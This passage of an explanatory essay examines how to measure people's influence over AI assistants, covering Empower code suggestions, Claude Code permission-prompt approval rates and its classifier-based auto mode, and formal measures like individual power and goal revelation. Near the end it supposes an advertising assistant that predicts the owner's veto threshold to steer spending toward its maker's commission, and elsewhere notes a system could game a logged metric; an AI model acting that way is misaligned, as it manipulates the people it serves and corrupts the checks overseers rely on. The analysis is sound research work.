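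## Accepting, rejecting and typing: a test in code assistants

Code-completion assistants suggest text while a programmer works. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and then types something, so the same person approves and steers many times in a few minutes. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained such assistants to increase the programmer's effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about what follows. Five of the six researchers had worked on ESR, which learned by trial and error alongside a simulated human. The new method, Empower, learns only from stored text.

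They wanted to fix a common annoyance in which an assistant suggests a large block of code and the programmer accepts it, then spends time repairing the one part where the assistant guessed wrong. An assistant that stopped before that part would leave the choice to the programmer.

### Completing only the predictable part

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To prepare the training data, Ellis and colleagues cut an existing program at a random point and used a language model to score the text that came next. They kept the longest stretch of $i$ tokens for which

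$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program up to the cut, $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability that the scoring language model assigns to the stretch of code that follows, and $\eta$ is a threshold. They then trained the assistant to produce that stretch and stop. The scoring model was not given the problem the program was supposed to solve, so it could base its predictions only on the code so far.

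Suppose the cut falls just after the word `for`, at the start of a loop, and the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Next token | Its probability | Probability of the stretch so far | Negative log, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| `in` | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| `range(` | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| `rows` | 0.30 | 0.25 | 2.01 |

The simulated study uses $\eta = 0.32$, so the whole stretch must have a probability above about 80%. The assistant learns to stop after `range(` and leaves the programmer to decide how many times the loop runs.

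The threshold applies to the running total, so it identifies decisions only approximately. At 0.32, a run of tokens that are each 99% predictable ends after 22 tokens, even if there is nothing to decide. With real people, the researchers used $\eta = 4$, which lets the assistant pass through three even choices between two options before it has to stop.

### What the entropy bound says

The link to empowerment is the ceiling that also limited the war veto, applied to a single token. Let $A$ be the next token the programmer would type, $F$ the future text and $s$ the program so far. Then

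$$I(A;F \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid F, s) \le H(A \mid s)$$

because the entropy being subtracted cannot be negative. The left side is the effective empowerment of the next token, and the right side is how unpredictable that token is. If a token is easy to predict, typing it can't carry much information about the future, and the programmer loses little by letting the assistant write it.

Nobody knows the true probabilities with which a person types each token, so Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from a single example, as $-\log_2 \hat{\pi}$ of the token the person wrote. On average, this estimate remains an upper bound on the entropy, and it is too high if the language model's probabilities differ from the person's. For any one token, it can be far off in either direction.

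The bound can also be too high. If $F$ is what the finished program does, a comment in the code carries 0 bits, however surprising its wording. If $F$ is the full text and nobody deletes anything, the bound is exact, but then every unpredictable token counts in full, including those in comments and variable names. Predictable tokens can also matter a great deal. A programmer who nearly always keeps databases private would probably still want to be asked when one should be public.

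None of this computes channel capacity. The programmer could type any token in the vocabulary at any point, and a choice among 100,000 tokens can carry up to 16.6 bits. The entropy is low where the programmer's habits are regular, even though they could still type anything there. Empower also doesn't measure whether the programmer's influence rose after a suggestion. It relies on the assumption that once the predictable text is filled in, what the programmer types next is more likely to be a real choice.

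### Simulated programmers

In the main experiment, the language model Gemma-3-27B simulated the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then, unless it judged the program finished, added up to ten tokens of its own. Gemma had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistants were trained on code from the same simulated programmer they later helped.

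The comparison assistants were the untrained models, with or without a limit on the length of suggestions, and models trained to continue the program for a set number of tokens. The figures show how often the finished program passed all its tests:

| Assistant model | Trained with Empower | Best comparison | Untrained, no length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
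| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.6% |

These large gains shrank for some pairings when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, simulated the programmer. The Qwen3-8B assistant then reached 21.8% with Empower, against 19.8% for the untrained model limited to ten tokens. The untrained model had more of its suggestions accepted (59% against 49%), so a higher acceptance rate did not mean more working programs. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, but that is close to the largest single gain in its tables. Against the baseline trained on 20-token continuations, the average over all six pairings is about 107%.

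The simulated programmers accepted between 32% and 67% of Empower's suggestions, while real people accepted 8%. One likely reason is that the simulated programmers were instructed to accept any suggestion, however minor, that helped and introduced no bug, whereas a person halfway through a thought can ignore the suggestion and keep typing.

### Eighteen real ones

Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. Each worked on one of two short Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each assistant in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of at most 20 tokens.

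| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more ($p = 0.015$). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but this difference was not significant ($p = 0.24$). The first $p$-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

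People clearly preferred the assistant that interrupted them less. It showed them roughly 9,000 characters of suggestions in 15 minutes, compared with 27,000 from the other assistant. They may have liked it because it stopped at decisions or just because it was brief, and the study can't separate these explanations because it didn't include another equally brief assistant. It also measured enjoyment, acceptance and deletions rather than whether people finished more programs.

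The acceptance rates limit how much information the verdicts could have conveyed. If every suggestion had the same chance of being accepted, independently of the others, each verdict would carry 0.40 bits with Empower and 0.33 with the other assistant. Any pattern in the verdicts would lower these figures. Over a whole session, the verdicts carry at most 84 bits with Empower and 111 with the other assistant. The total is higher for the other assistant, which people liked less, because it made more suggestions.

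Both totals are tiny compared with the information in typing. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister give for a skilled typist, 84 bits takes less than nine seconds. Even if a programmer spent most of the session thinking, a line or two of original code would probably carry more information than all their decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Most of the programmer's influence must have come through typing, and Empower is designed to leave it there.

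### When people approve nearly everything

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code by itself, and the person's part is often to say yes or no. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its agent Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, the requests an agent makes before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an acceptance rate of 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

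| What the person judges | Approved | Most information per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Empower's code suggestions | 8% | 0.40 bits |
| Permission prompts, earlier figure | 93% | 0.37 bits |
| Permission prompts, later figure | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| Plans in Claude Code | 61% | 0.96 bits |

Twenty decisions on plans can therefore carry about as much information as a hundred on permission prompts. These amounts are upper bounds on effective empowerment, while the capacity of a working reject button remains 1 bit per prompt.

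We would see a 97% approval rate if nearly all the proposals were good, but also if people had stopped reading them. The verdicts could carry their full 0.19 bits about what runs next even if they carried no information about the commands themselves, as with the reviewer who tossed a coin.

The most direct way to tell the two explanations apart is to plant bad proposals. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests inattention, since the danger was in the command each time. If the same people rejected harmless commands 3% of the time, and half of all commands were dangerous, each decision to accept or reject would give 0.03 bits of information about whether the command was dangerous,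 out of a possible 1 bit.

The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Still, these results are hard to read as evidence of careful review, and so are people's own accounts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of the software practitioners surveyed said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

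Some of this may be sensible. Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten practitioners for *Waypoint* (2026), and half of them had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the code afterwards. Those reasons are weaker for actions that leave no trace in the code, such as sending a password to another machine. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without a close look. The figure for less careful reviewers was 67%, and the difference was not significant.

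Besides planted errors, useful data would include how long people looked at a request, whether they opened the details, and how often they later reversed an approval. An independent judgment of each proposal's quality would help most, because it would show whether people reject worse proposals more often during real work.

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks the agent's actions, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Users may well be safer, but they approve fewer actions themselves. They influence individual actions mainly through their instructions, which the classifier reads when deciding whether the user authorised something.

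### Agents that work for hours

Ellis and colleagues suggest extending Empower to agents that predict when a person would take an action and then take it for them. This would be a problem for permission prompts because people approve most of them. A "yes" with a probability of 97% carries only 0.04 bits of information, so an agent with the strict threshold of 0.32 would skip seven prompts in a row before asking, and one with a threshold of 4 would skip 91. If people approve because they are tired, the method would treat their fatigue as a preference. Salerno and colleagues warn designers of permission systems against the same mistake.

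The threshold also works poorly for long tasks. If each action is 90% predictable, the strict version stops after two actions. Claude Code already averages about ten actions per instruction, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), and some companies leave it running overnight. Stopping at every surprise would make an agent useless for such tasks, so it needs to find the few choices that the person would want to make.

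People already divide the work roughly along these lines. In the roughly 400,000 sessions Anthropic analysed, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). They also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. When the agent stopped by itself, the most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches.

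So stopping still makes sense, but the timing matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a key piece of information from agents' instructions and supplied it partway through the work. On one set of tasks, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was:

| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Input data missing |
|---|---|---|
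| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal has to find out almost immediately, but it can learn about missing constraints later. On a set of code-repair tasks, supplying a missing constraint 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. The agents were poor at choosing when to ask. When free to do so, one model asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and another never asked. These were older models on tasks of at most about 120 actions, so the percentages may not apply to a full day's work. If they did, it would be best to settle the goal of an eight-hour run within the first 48 minutes.

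An agent can ask early by putting the decisions into a plan. Waypoint, built by Felder and colleagues, shows the agent's assumptions and lets the developer edit them before work starts. The 16 developers who tried it reported more control than with the plan modes of existing agents, but they spent longer reviewing. The extra review time is easier to justify before an overnight run than before a two-minute edit.

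A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Only the second preference resembles Empower's rule, because the language model may give a high probability to a production change that the developer still wants to review first.

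## Why influence over the world is not the same as reaching one's goals

The formula for empowerment has no term for a person's goals. Yet developers who want an agent to ask before it changes production code care about that decision because of their goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define an alternative measure that adds up a person's chances of attaining many possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how the two measures are related and give examples in which a person has high empowerment but cannot attain any goal.

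### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of world states in which the person would have what they want. A person's capability for a goal is the probability that they would attain it if they pursued it, reduced for delay. For a person $h$ in state $s$ with goal $g$, it is

$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

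The discount $\gamma_h$ lies between 0 and 1. The average in the last line is over what might happen next if the person pursues $g$ while the assistant and everybody else behave as the model predicts. Suppose somebody asks a voice assistant to call a friend, the assistant recognizes the request eight times in ten, and there is time for two attempts. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, the person's capability before the second attempt is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Before the first it is $0.9 \times (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.72) \approx 0.85$. Without the discount, the probability of getting through is 0.96.

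Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list $\mathcal{G}_h$:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_h} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, which are conditions they think any such measure should meet. Under the neutrality axiom, only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. Under a further axiom, a goal equally attainable in two situations should not affect which of them gives more power. Given these two axioms and the requirement that more capability always means more power, the measure must be a sum over goals, possibly rescaled.

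The exponent $\zeta$ comes from a preference for attaining goals reliably. If capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, power must rise, so a person with chances of 90% and 10% at two goals has more power than one with 50% at each. This requires $\zeta$ to be greater than 1. The logarithm comes from requiring that power add up across independent choices. Someone who can choose any of four dinners and any of eight films can attain 32 combinations, and their 2 bits and 3 bits should add up to 5.

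The preference for reliability is the most debatable of these. Welfare economists usually assume that moving resources from the better-off to the worse-off is an improvement. Heitzig and Potham deliberately reverse this for goals, but a young person choosing a career might prefer even chances in two professions to a near-certainty in one.

But the axiom captures something that empowerment leaves out. Heitzig and Potham had earlier compared a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If one toss decides between tea and coffee and the other between cake and fruit, the person's empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for a choice between tea and cake, because their action determines which pair the result comes from. At $\zeta = 2$, their individual power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits for the coin tosses, compared with 1 bit for the certain outcomes.

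Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$ because it makes the scale symmetrical. With four possible endings, each of them a goal, the scores are:

| Who or what settles the ending | Empowerment | Individual power at $\zeta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Nobody, because it is always the same | 0 | 0 |
| Pure chance | 0 | −2 bits |

They read the last row as a case where nature has all the power.

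### The two measures in a single choice

Heitzig and Potham compare individual power with empowerment for a person who makes one choice, with every outcome as a separate goal. If the person always picks the best action for their goal and $\zeta = 1$, individual power is never lower than empowerment. They conjecture that something similar holds for sequences of choices.

The stop command that worked nine times in ten shows how this comes out, and how it changes when people make mistakes. The two goals are a stopped machine and a running one:

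| The person | Chance of stopping it, if they want to | Chance of keeping it running, if they want to | Individual power, $\zeta = 1$ | Individual power, $\zeta = 2$ | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the right input | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Uses the wrong input one time in five | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.76 bits |

If a person is fallible, their empowerment stays the same, because it assumes the best use of the inputs. Their individual power falls below it, which seems right for a measure of what somebody can achieve.

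Computing empowerment requires only the channel from the person's actions to future states. Computing individual power also requires a list of possible goals and a model of how a person would pursue each one, including goals they don't have. An error in the list or the model produces a wrong score even if the channel is right.

### From attaining goals to revealing them

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third, which they call goal revelation. Let $G$ be the goal a person pursues and $\xi$ the sequence of states that follows over $T$ steps. Goal revelation is the mutual information between them:

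$$\mathrm{Rev}(s) = I(G; \xi \mid s)$$

The mutual information between a person's goal and the resulting states is the average number of bits an observer would learn about the goal by watching only the states. If the observer starts with $N$ equally likely candidate goals, it can't exceed $\log_2 N$. It is zero if the person acts the same way whatever their goal, or if their actions don't affect the states.

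The main result is a chain of inequalities:

$$\underbrace{B(s)}_{\text{floor from attainment}} \le \underbrace{\mathrm{Rev}(s)}_{\text{goal revelation}} \le \underbrace{I(A_h \to \xi \mid s)}_{\text{realised directed information}} \le \underbrace{\mathfrak{E}_h(s)}_{\text{empowerment}}$$

The directed information here is what the person's actual behaviour generates.

The floor $B$ exists because people who get what they want show what they wanted. Suppose four goals exclude one another, and a person attains whichever they pursue nine times in ten. An observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got will be right at least nine times in ten. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, limits how much uncertainty can remain when a guess is wrong with probability $e$:

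$$H(G \mid \xi) \le h(e) + e \log_2(N-1)$$

The term $h(e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, and the other term covers the uncertainty about which of the remaining goals is correct if it is. With $e = 0.1$ and $N = 4$, at most 0.63 of the 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues express this floor in terms of individual power by setting $e = 1 - 2^{I_h}/N$. The fraction $2^{I_h}/N$ is the average of $C^\zeta$ over the list, which is never more than the person's average chance of success. The floor is zero when individual power is zero or negative, and rises to $\log_2 N$ when the person is certain to reach every goal. Maximising individual power therefore maximises the floor on goal revelation, but goal revelation itself can fall while the floor rises.

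The next inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The ordinary rule that information can't increase as it passes along a chain isn't enough to prove it, because people react to what they see, which breaks the chain. Suppose someone hopes a coin will land on a particular side, watches it land, and cheers if they get their wish. You can't work out the wish from the coin alone, but you can if you also know whether they cheered. Massey's converse, a theorem about channels with feedback, avoids this problem by counting only what the actions contribute to each new state. The difference between directed information and goal revelation is the information in choices that the goal doesn't explain, such as random exploration.

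The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the person could behave, including the way they actually behave.

The room with four unlocked doors shows how far apart the four quantities can be. Let the goals be the four rooms behind the doors, with one step to reach them and $\zeta = 1$:

| What the person does | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
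|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the room they want | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Goes there half the time, otherwise to another room at random | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Picks any room at random | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Never leaves the chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 |

Someone who knows which of $N$ goals they want and goes straight for it needs only $\log_2 N$ bits of empowerment. If they have more, the surplus doesn't mean they are using their options badly. But an assistant that maximises empowerment will work to increase this surplus.

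### Switches that serve no goal

The board of seven useless switches, which gave a person more than twice the empowerment of a set of useful controls, comes from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' proof that high empowerment guarantees nothing further down the chain. In their construction, the person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it, and their goal is to enter one particular room. The assistant either connects the switches and blocks the rooms, or opens the rooms and disconnects the switches. Over three steps, the results are:

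| | Switches connected | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | $8^3 = 512$ | $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining the goal | 0 | 100% |
| Individual power | −∞ | 2 bits |

Over $T$ steps, $m$ switches score $T\log_2(m+1)$ bits and $N$ goals score $\log_2(NT+1)$. The switches always score higher if there are at least $N+1$ of them, so five switches are enough to outscore four rooms. Over ten steps instead of three, seven switches score 30 bits and four rooms score 5.36.

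An assistant is unlikely to build such a board on purpose, but the real world is full of things that a person could control but doesn't care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that we care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is. The theorem that linked ESR's objective to human reward doesn't rule out this problem, because it assumes that people's wants are spread evenly over all states. Under that assumption, somebody is as likely to want a particular arrangement of switches as anything else.

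The person could also use the switches to signal their goal, for example by flipping switch 3 if they want room 3. Goal revelation would then rise from zero to its maximum of 2 bits, but the person would still be in the hub.

### Scrambled controls

Goal revelation can also be high when the controls work well but produce the wrong things. Suppose a person has two goals and a button for each. Each button brings about its goal nine times in ten and otherwise produces a failure that looks the same for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because an observer can identify the goal with certainty from the outcome nine times in ten and learns nothing about it the rest of the time. The attainment floor is 0.53 bits.

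Now somebody swaps the wires, and the person keeps pressing the same buttons. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal nine times in ten, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person's success rate has fallen from 90% to zero, and the floor has also fallen to zero. If these two buttons are the person's only actions, their empowerment is 0.9 bits both before and after the swap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, in general, no quantity that stays the same when the goals are relabelled can guarantee any capability.

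In practice, most people would soon notice the swap and start pressing the other button, which would restore their success rate to 90%. Their capability would therefore be higher under a model of human behaviour that allows for learning than under one that assumes fixed habits, so individual power depends heavily on the model used. Learning is much harder when there are many controls, when the mapping between controls and results keeps changing, or when results appear long after the action.

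Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) encountered this problem in *First Contact* while designing interfaces for users whose intentions are unknown. They wanted the interfaces to learn to translate users' signals, such as hand gestures or eye movements, into commands for a machine. They observed that randomly rearranging the keys on a keyboard makes it very hard to use but leaves the mutual information between keypresses and characters unchanged.

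Their solution relies on the idea that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. They therefore added a term for how closely the command $x_t$ depends on the situation $s_t$:

$$I(s_t; x_t) + I(x_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = I\big(x_t; (s_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

The term on the left is high if the person gives varied commands overall but a predictable one in each situation. Someone who has mastered a mouse always pushes right when the target is to the right, while someone struggling with a scrambled mouse tries different directions.

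Twelve people tested this with a mouse whose movements the program rotated by some angle. The program tried up to 30 angles with each person, recorded ten attempts at each, and searched for the angle with the highest score, without knowing where the targets were. It usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees. The formula gives both the same score as long as people handle them consistently, and people could, since at 180 degrees they only had to do the opposite of what they normally did. Two participants said that angles near 90 degrees were harder. The scores also matched performance closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

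The experiment therefore showed that the controls did get scrambled, but that this was fairly harmless, at least when the reversal was simple enough to learn in a few tries. Participants agreed that the system improved over time, rating this 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for random rotations. They rated how much control they felt at 4.9 and 4.1 respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference.

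Reddy and colleagues also checked the score against existing recordings of people typing by eye gaze, steering a robot arm and playing *Lunar Lander*. Its average rank correlation with success was 0.43. But in one set of *Lunar Lander* recordings, the score was lower when people did better. In those recordings, the assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the pilot's commands, which reduced the pilot's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the flight. The correlation became positive when the score measured the commands' effect on the end of the flight instead. Reddy and colleagues say that choosing how far ahead to measure requires knowing the timescale on which the user wants control, which is some knowledge of their goals.

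### How often the measures agree

The switchboard and the swapped wires are extreme cases. To test less contrived ones, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, each leading to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. The outcomes were also the goals, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

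Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits. Goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits, or 85% of empowerment, and the attainment floor averaged 0.274 bits. Goal revelation fell short of its maximum of 2.32 bits mostly because the outcomes were noisy. In a third of the states, two goals had the same best action, so an observer could not have told them apart even without noise.

Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of the environments, while goal revelation and the attainment floor did so in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, since two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Even when the measures disagreed, they were usually close, since the state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

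But the simulation's design favoured agreement between empowerment and goal revelation. Every outcome was a goal, so no useless switches inflated empowerment, and every action did what the person expected. Adding useless switches or scrambling the effects of actions could reduce the agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.86 with three goals and four actions, and 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. Real environments have far more goals and actions, and most of what happens in them is nobody's goal. The results support using empowerment as a rough guide where an analyst has already removed everything irrelevant, but provide little evidence about other settings.

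### Checking the logs of a deployed system

Individual power depends on how people would fare with goals they don't currently have, which no record of their behaviour can show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore offer a second lower bound on goal revelation, the satisfaction floor, that a company could estimate from its own logs. It also allows goals to overlap, as "have lunch" and "eat something healthy" do. It uses two statistics:

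- Efficacy, $\bar P$, is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing.
- Specificity, $\bar K$, is the average number of goals on the list that come true in a session, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. Despite the name, a lower number means a more specific result.

With $N$ goals on the list, all equally likely, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Rev}(s) \ge \bar P \log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}$$

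The fraction $\bar K/N$ is the success rate after shuffling the records so that each session is judged against a randomly picked goal. The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the real success rate and the shuffled one. If the two rates are equal, the records contain no evidence that people's goals affected the outcomes.

With ten goals on the list, the formula gives:

| What the system does | Efficacy | Specificity | Satisfaction floor |
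|---|---|---|---|
| Always fulfils the pursued goal and no other | 100% | 1 | 3.32 bits |
| Usually fulfils the pursued goal, often with others | 80% | 2 | 1.20 bits |
| Fulfils the same eight goals whatever people want | 80% | 8 | 0 |
| Fulfils two goals, but never the pursued one | 0% | 2 | 0.32 bits |

The second and third systems satisfy people equally often, but only the second responds to them. A customer-satisfaction score would not show this difference. The last row shows why the floor is not enough on its own. A system that reliably frustrates people also reveals what they wanted, so anyone using the measure should also check that efficacy is higher than $\bar K/N$.

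The calculation requires a label for every goal in every session, and measuring efficacy also requires knowing which goal the person was pursuing. An automatic check could supply many of the labels if the goals are precisely defined. Finding out which goal each person was pursuing is harder, and the most obvious method is to ask them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training an AI system to raise this floor, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. Under the formula, for example, the second system in the table could raise its floor from 1.20 to 1.97 bits by preventing goals that nobody was pursuing from coming true, which would lower its specificity from 2 to 1. Nobody would be better off, and people who had enjoyed the side benefits would lose them. A system could also steer people towards goals that are easy to fulfil. The floor is more useful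 for monitoring, for example to check whether a new version of an assistant has become less responsive to what people want.

### Whose list of goals?

Defenders of empowerment can reply that nobody knows what another person wants, that people's wants change, and that any list of goals reflects the judgement of whoever writes it. Empowerment appears to avoid all three problems.

Heitzig and Potham agree about the first two, which is why they use a list of possible goals instead of trying to infer a person's actual ones. The list stays correct if the person switches from one goal on it to another. They suggest that developers could derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without data on any individual. As a compromise, they also suggest that the assistant could give more weight to some goals as it learns about the person.

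The third problem, which Heitzig and Potham concede, is more serious. Some goals come in many more variations than others, so a list of goals can distort the results, or somebody could manipulate it. Suppose a list contains four goals that matter a great deal, such as staying healthy and keeping a home, and 1,000 goals of the form "hear this particular song". Someone who can attain all of them has 9.972 bits of individual power. If they can no longer attain the four important ones, they still have 9.966 bits.

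Overlapping goals cause a different distortion. Capability is the probability that a goal comes true when a person pursues it, which can be high even if their effort makes no difference. The system that fulfilled the same eight goals whatever people wanted would give each person a capability of 1 for all eight, and therefore 3 bits of individual power, although they had no influence over anything. Mutually exclusive goals avoid this because no outcome can satisfy more than one of them.

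Heitzig and Potham consider treating every possible state of the world as a goal to avoid having to list goals. The useless switches would then count toward a person's power again. In three steps, a person can reach 64 arrangements of the seven switches, which is 6 bits of individual power without discounting. With the rooms open, they can end in the hub or in one of four rooms, which is 2.32 bits.

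Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms imply that a person's freedom depends only on how many options they have, a rule they called naive. In a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of such a count. At the other extreme, standard economic theory values a set of options only by the best one in it. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that by this standard, a person who lost every option except their favourite would be no worse off.

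Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, reviews a position between the two, which compares sets of options using several preferences that a person might turn out to have. It ranks one set above another only if the first does at least as well under every preference. A list of goals works in a similar way. But if the list includes every logically possible preference and treats all of them as equally likely, one natural way of completing the ranking leads back to counting options. An alternative to counting therefore requires some judgement about which preferences are plausible.

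Empowerment also requires a judgement about what to include, because an analyst has to choose which variables to record. Leaving the switches out of the state is the same decision as leaving them off a list of goals. Choosing between the measures is partly choosing where to make that judgement. A list of goals seems the better place, because people affected by the system can read it and object to what is missing, which is much harder with a list of state variables. This advantage is smaller if the model of how people pursue those goals is poor, or if nobody outside the company can inspect it.

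Empowerment still has one use that requires no list of goals. It is an upper limit on everything below it in the chain of inequalities, so low empowerment is bad for people whatever they want. A person with 1 bit of empowerment can't achieve an average success rate above 81% across any four mutually exclusive goals. For eight goals the limit is 63%, and for sixteen it is 49%. With zero empowerment, the person can do no better than chance.

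## When the AI system decides which options people have

In the room with four doors, the assistant's policy was part of the human's channel. Many AI systems also create the options, as well as opening or closing existing ones. They draft the plan that somebody approves or the list that somebody picks from. Such a system determines the person's empowerment score, and it can make that score high while deciding nearly everything else about the outcome.

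### One proposal, take it or leave it

Suppose an assistant manages advertising for a small shop. Each month it proposes a budget, which the owner approves or rejects. If the owner rejects it, the shop spends nothing on advertising that month. The owner would like to spend $4,000, but the assistant's objective favours spending $10,000, perhaps because its maker earns a commission. Spending $4,000 too much is as bad for the owner as spending $4,000 too little, so they will accept any budget up to $8,000. An assistant that can predict this proposes $8,000, and the owner approves it.

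Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this situation for public spending. Their proposer was an official, such as a school superintendent, who wanted the largest budget that a majority of voters would pass. The voters could not hold out for a better offer because nobody else could make one. The advertising example works the same way but has only one voter.

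The owner's veto has a capacity of 1 bit because their answer decides between spending $8,000 and spending nothing. Their effective empowerment is zero because they always say yes. Neither figure describes the situation well. The owner never uses the veto, but it keeps spending $2,000 below the assistant's target. Even so, the owner ends up no better off than with no advertising.

The budget also depends on what the owner wants, since an owner who wanted $3,000 would get a proposal of $6,000. Anyone who knew how the assistant worked could infer the owner's ideal from the budget, even though the owner's answers carry no information. The chain of inequalities that puts empowerment above goal revelation doesn't cover this case, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the assistant cannot observe the person's goal. Here the goal affects the world through the assistant's forecast rather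 than through the owner's actions.

What happens after a refusal matters a great deal:

| Spending if the owner refuses | Most the owner will approve | Distance from the owner's ideal | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | 1 bit |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | 1 bit |
| $3,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 1 bit |
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | 0 bits |

The owner would therefore gain by letting the assistant spend $2,000 a month without asking, because the shop would still have some advertising if the owner refused a proposal. Romer and Rosenthal found the same apparent paradox: most voters may be better off if the official can impose some tax without their approval. Empowerment doesn't reflect this improvement. It is 1 bit in the first three rows and zero in the last, where the owner gets exactly what they want.

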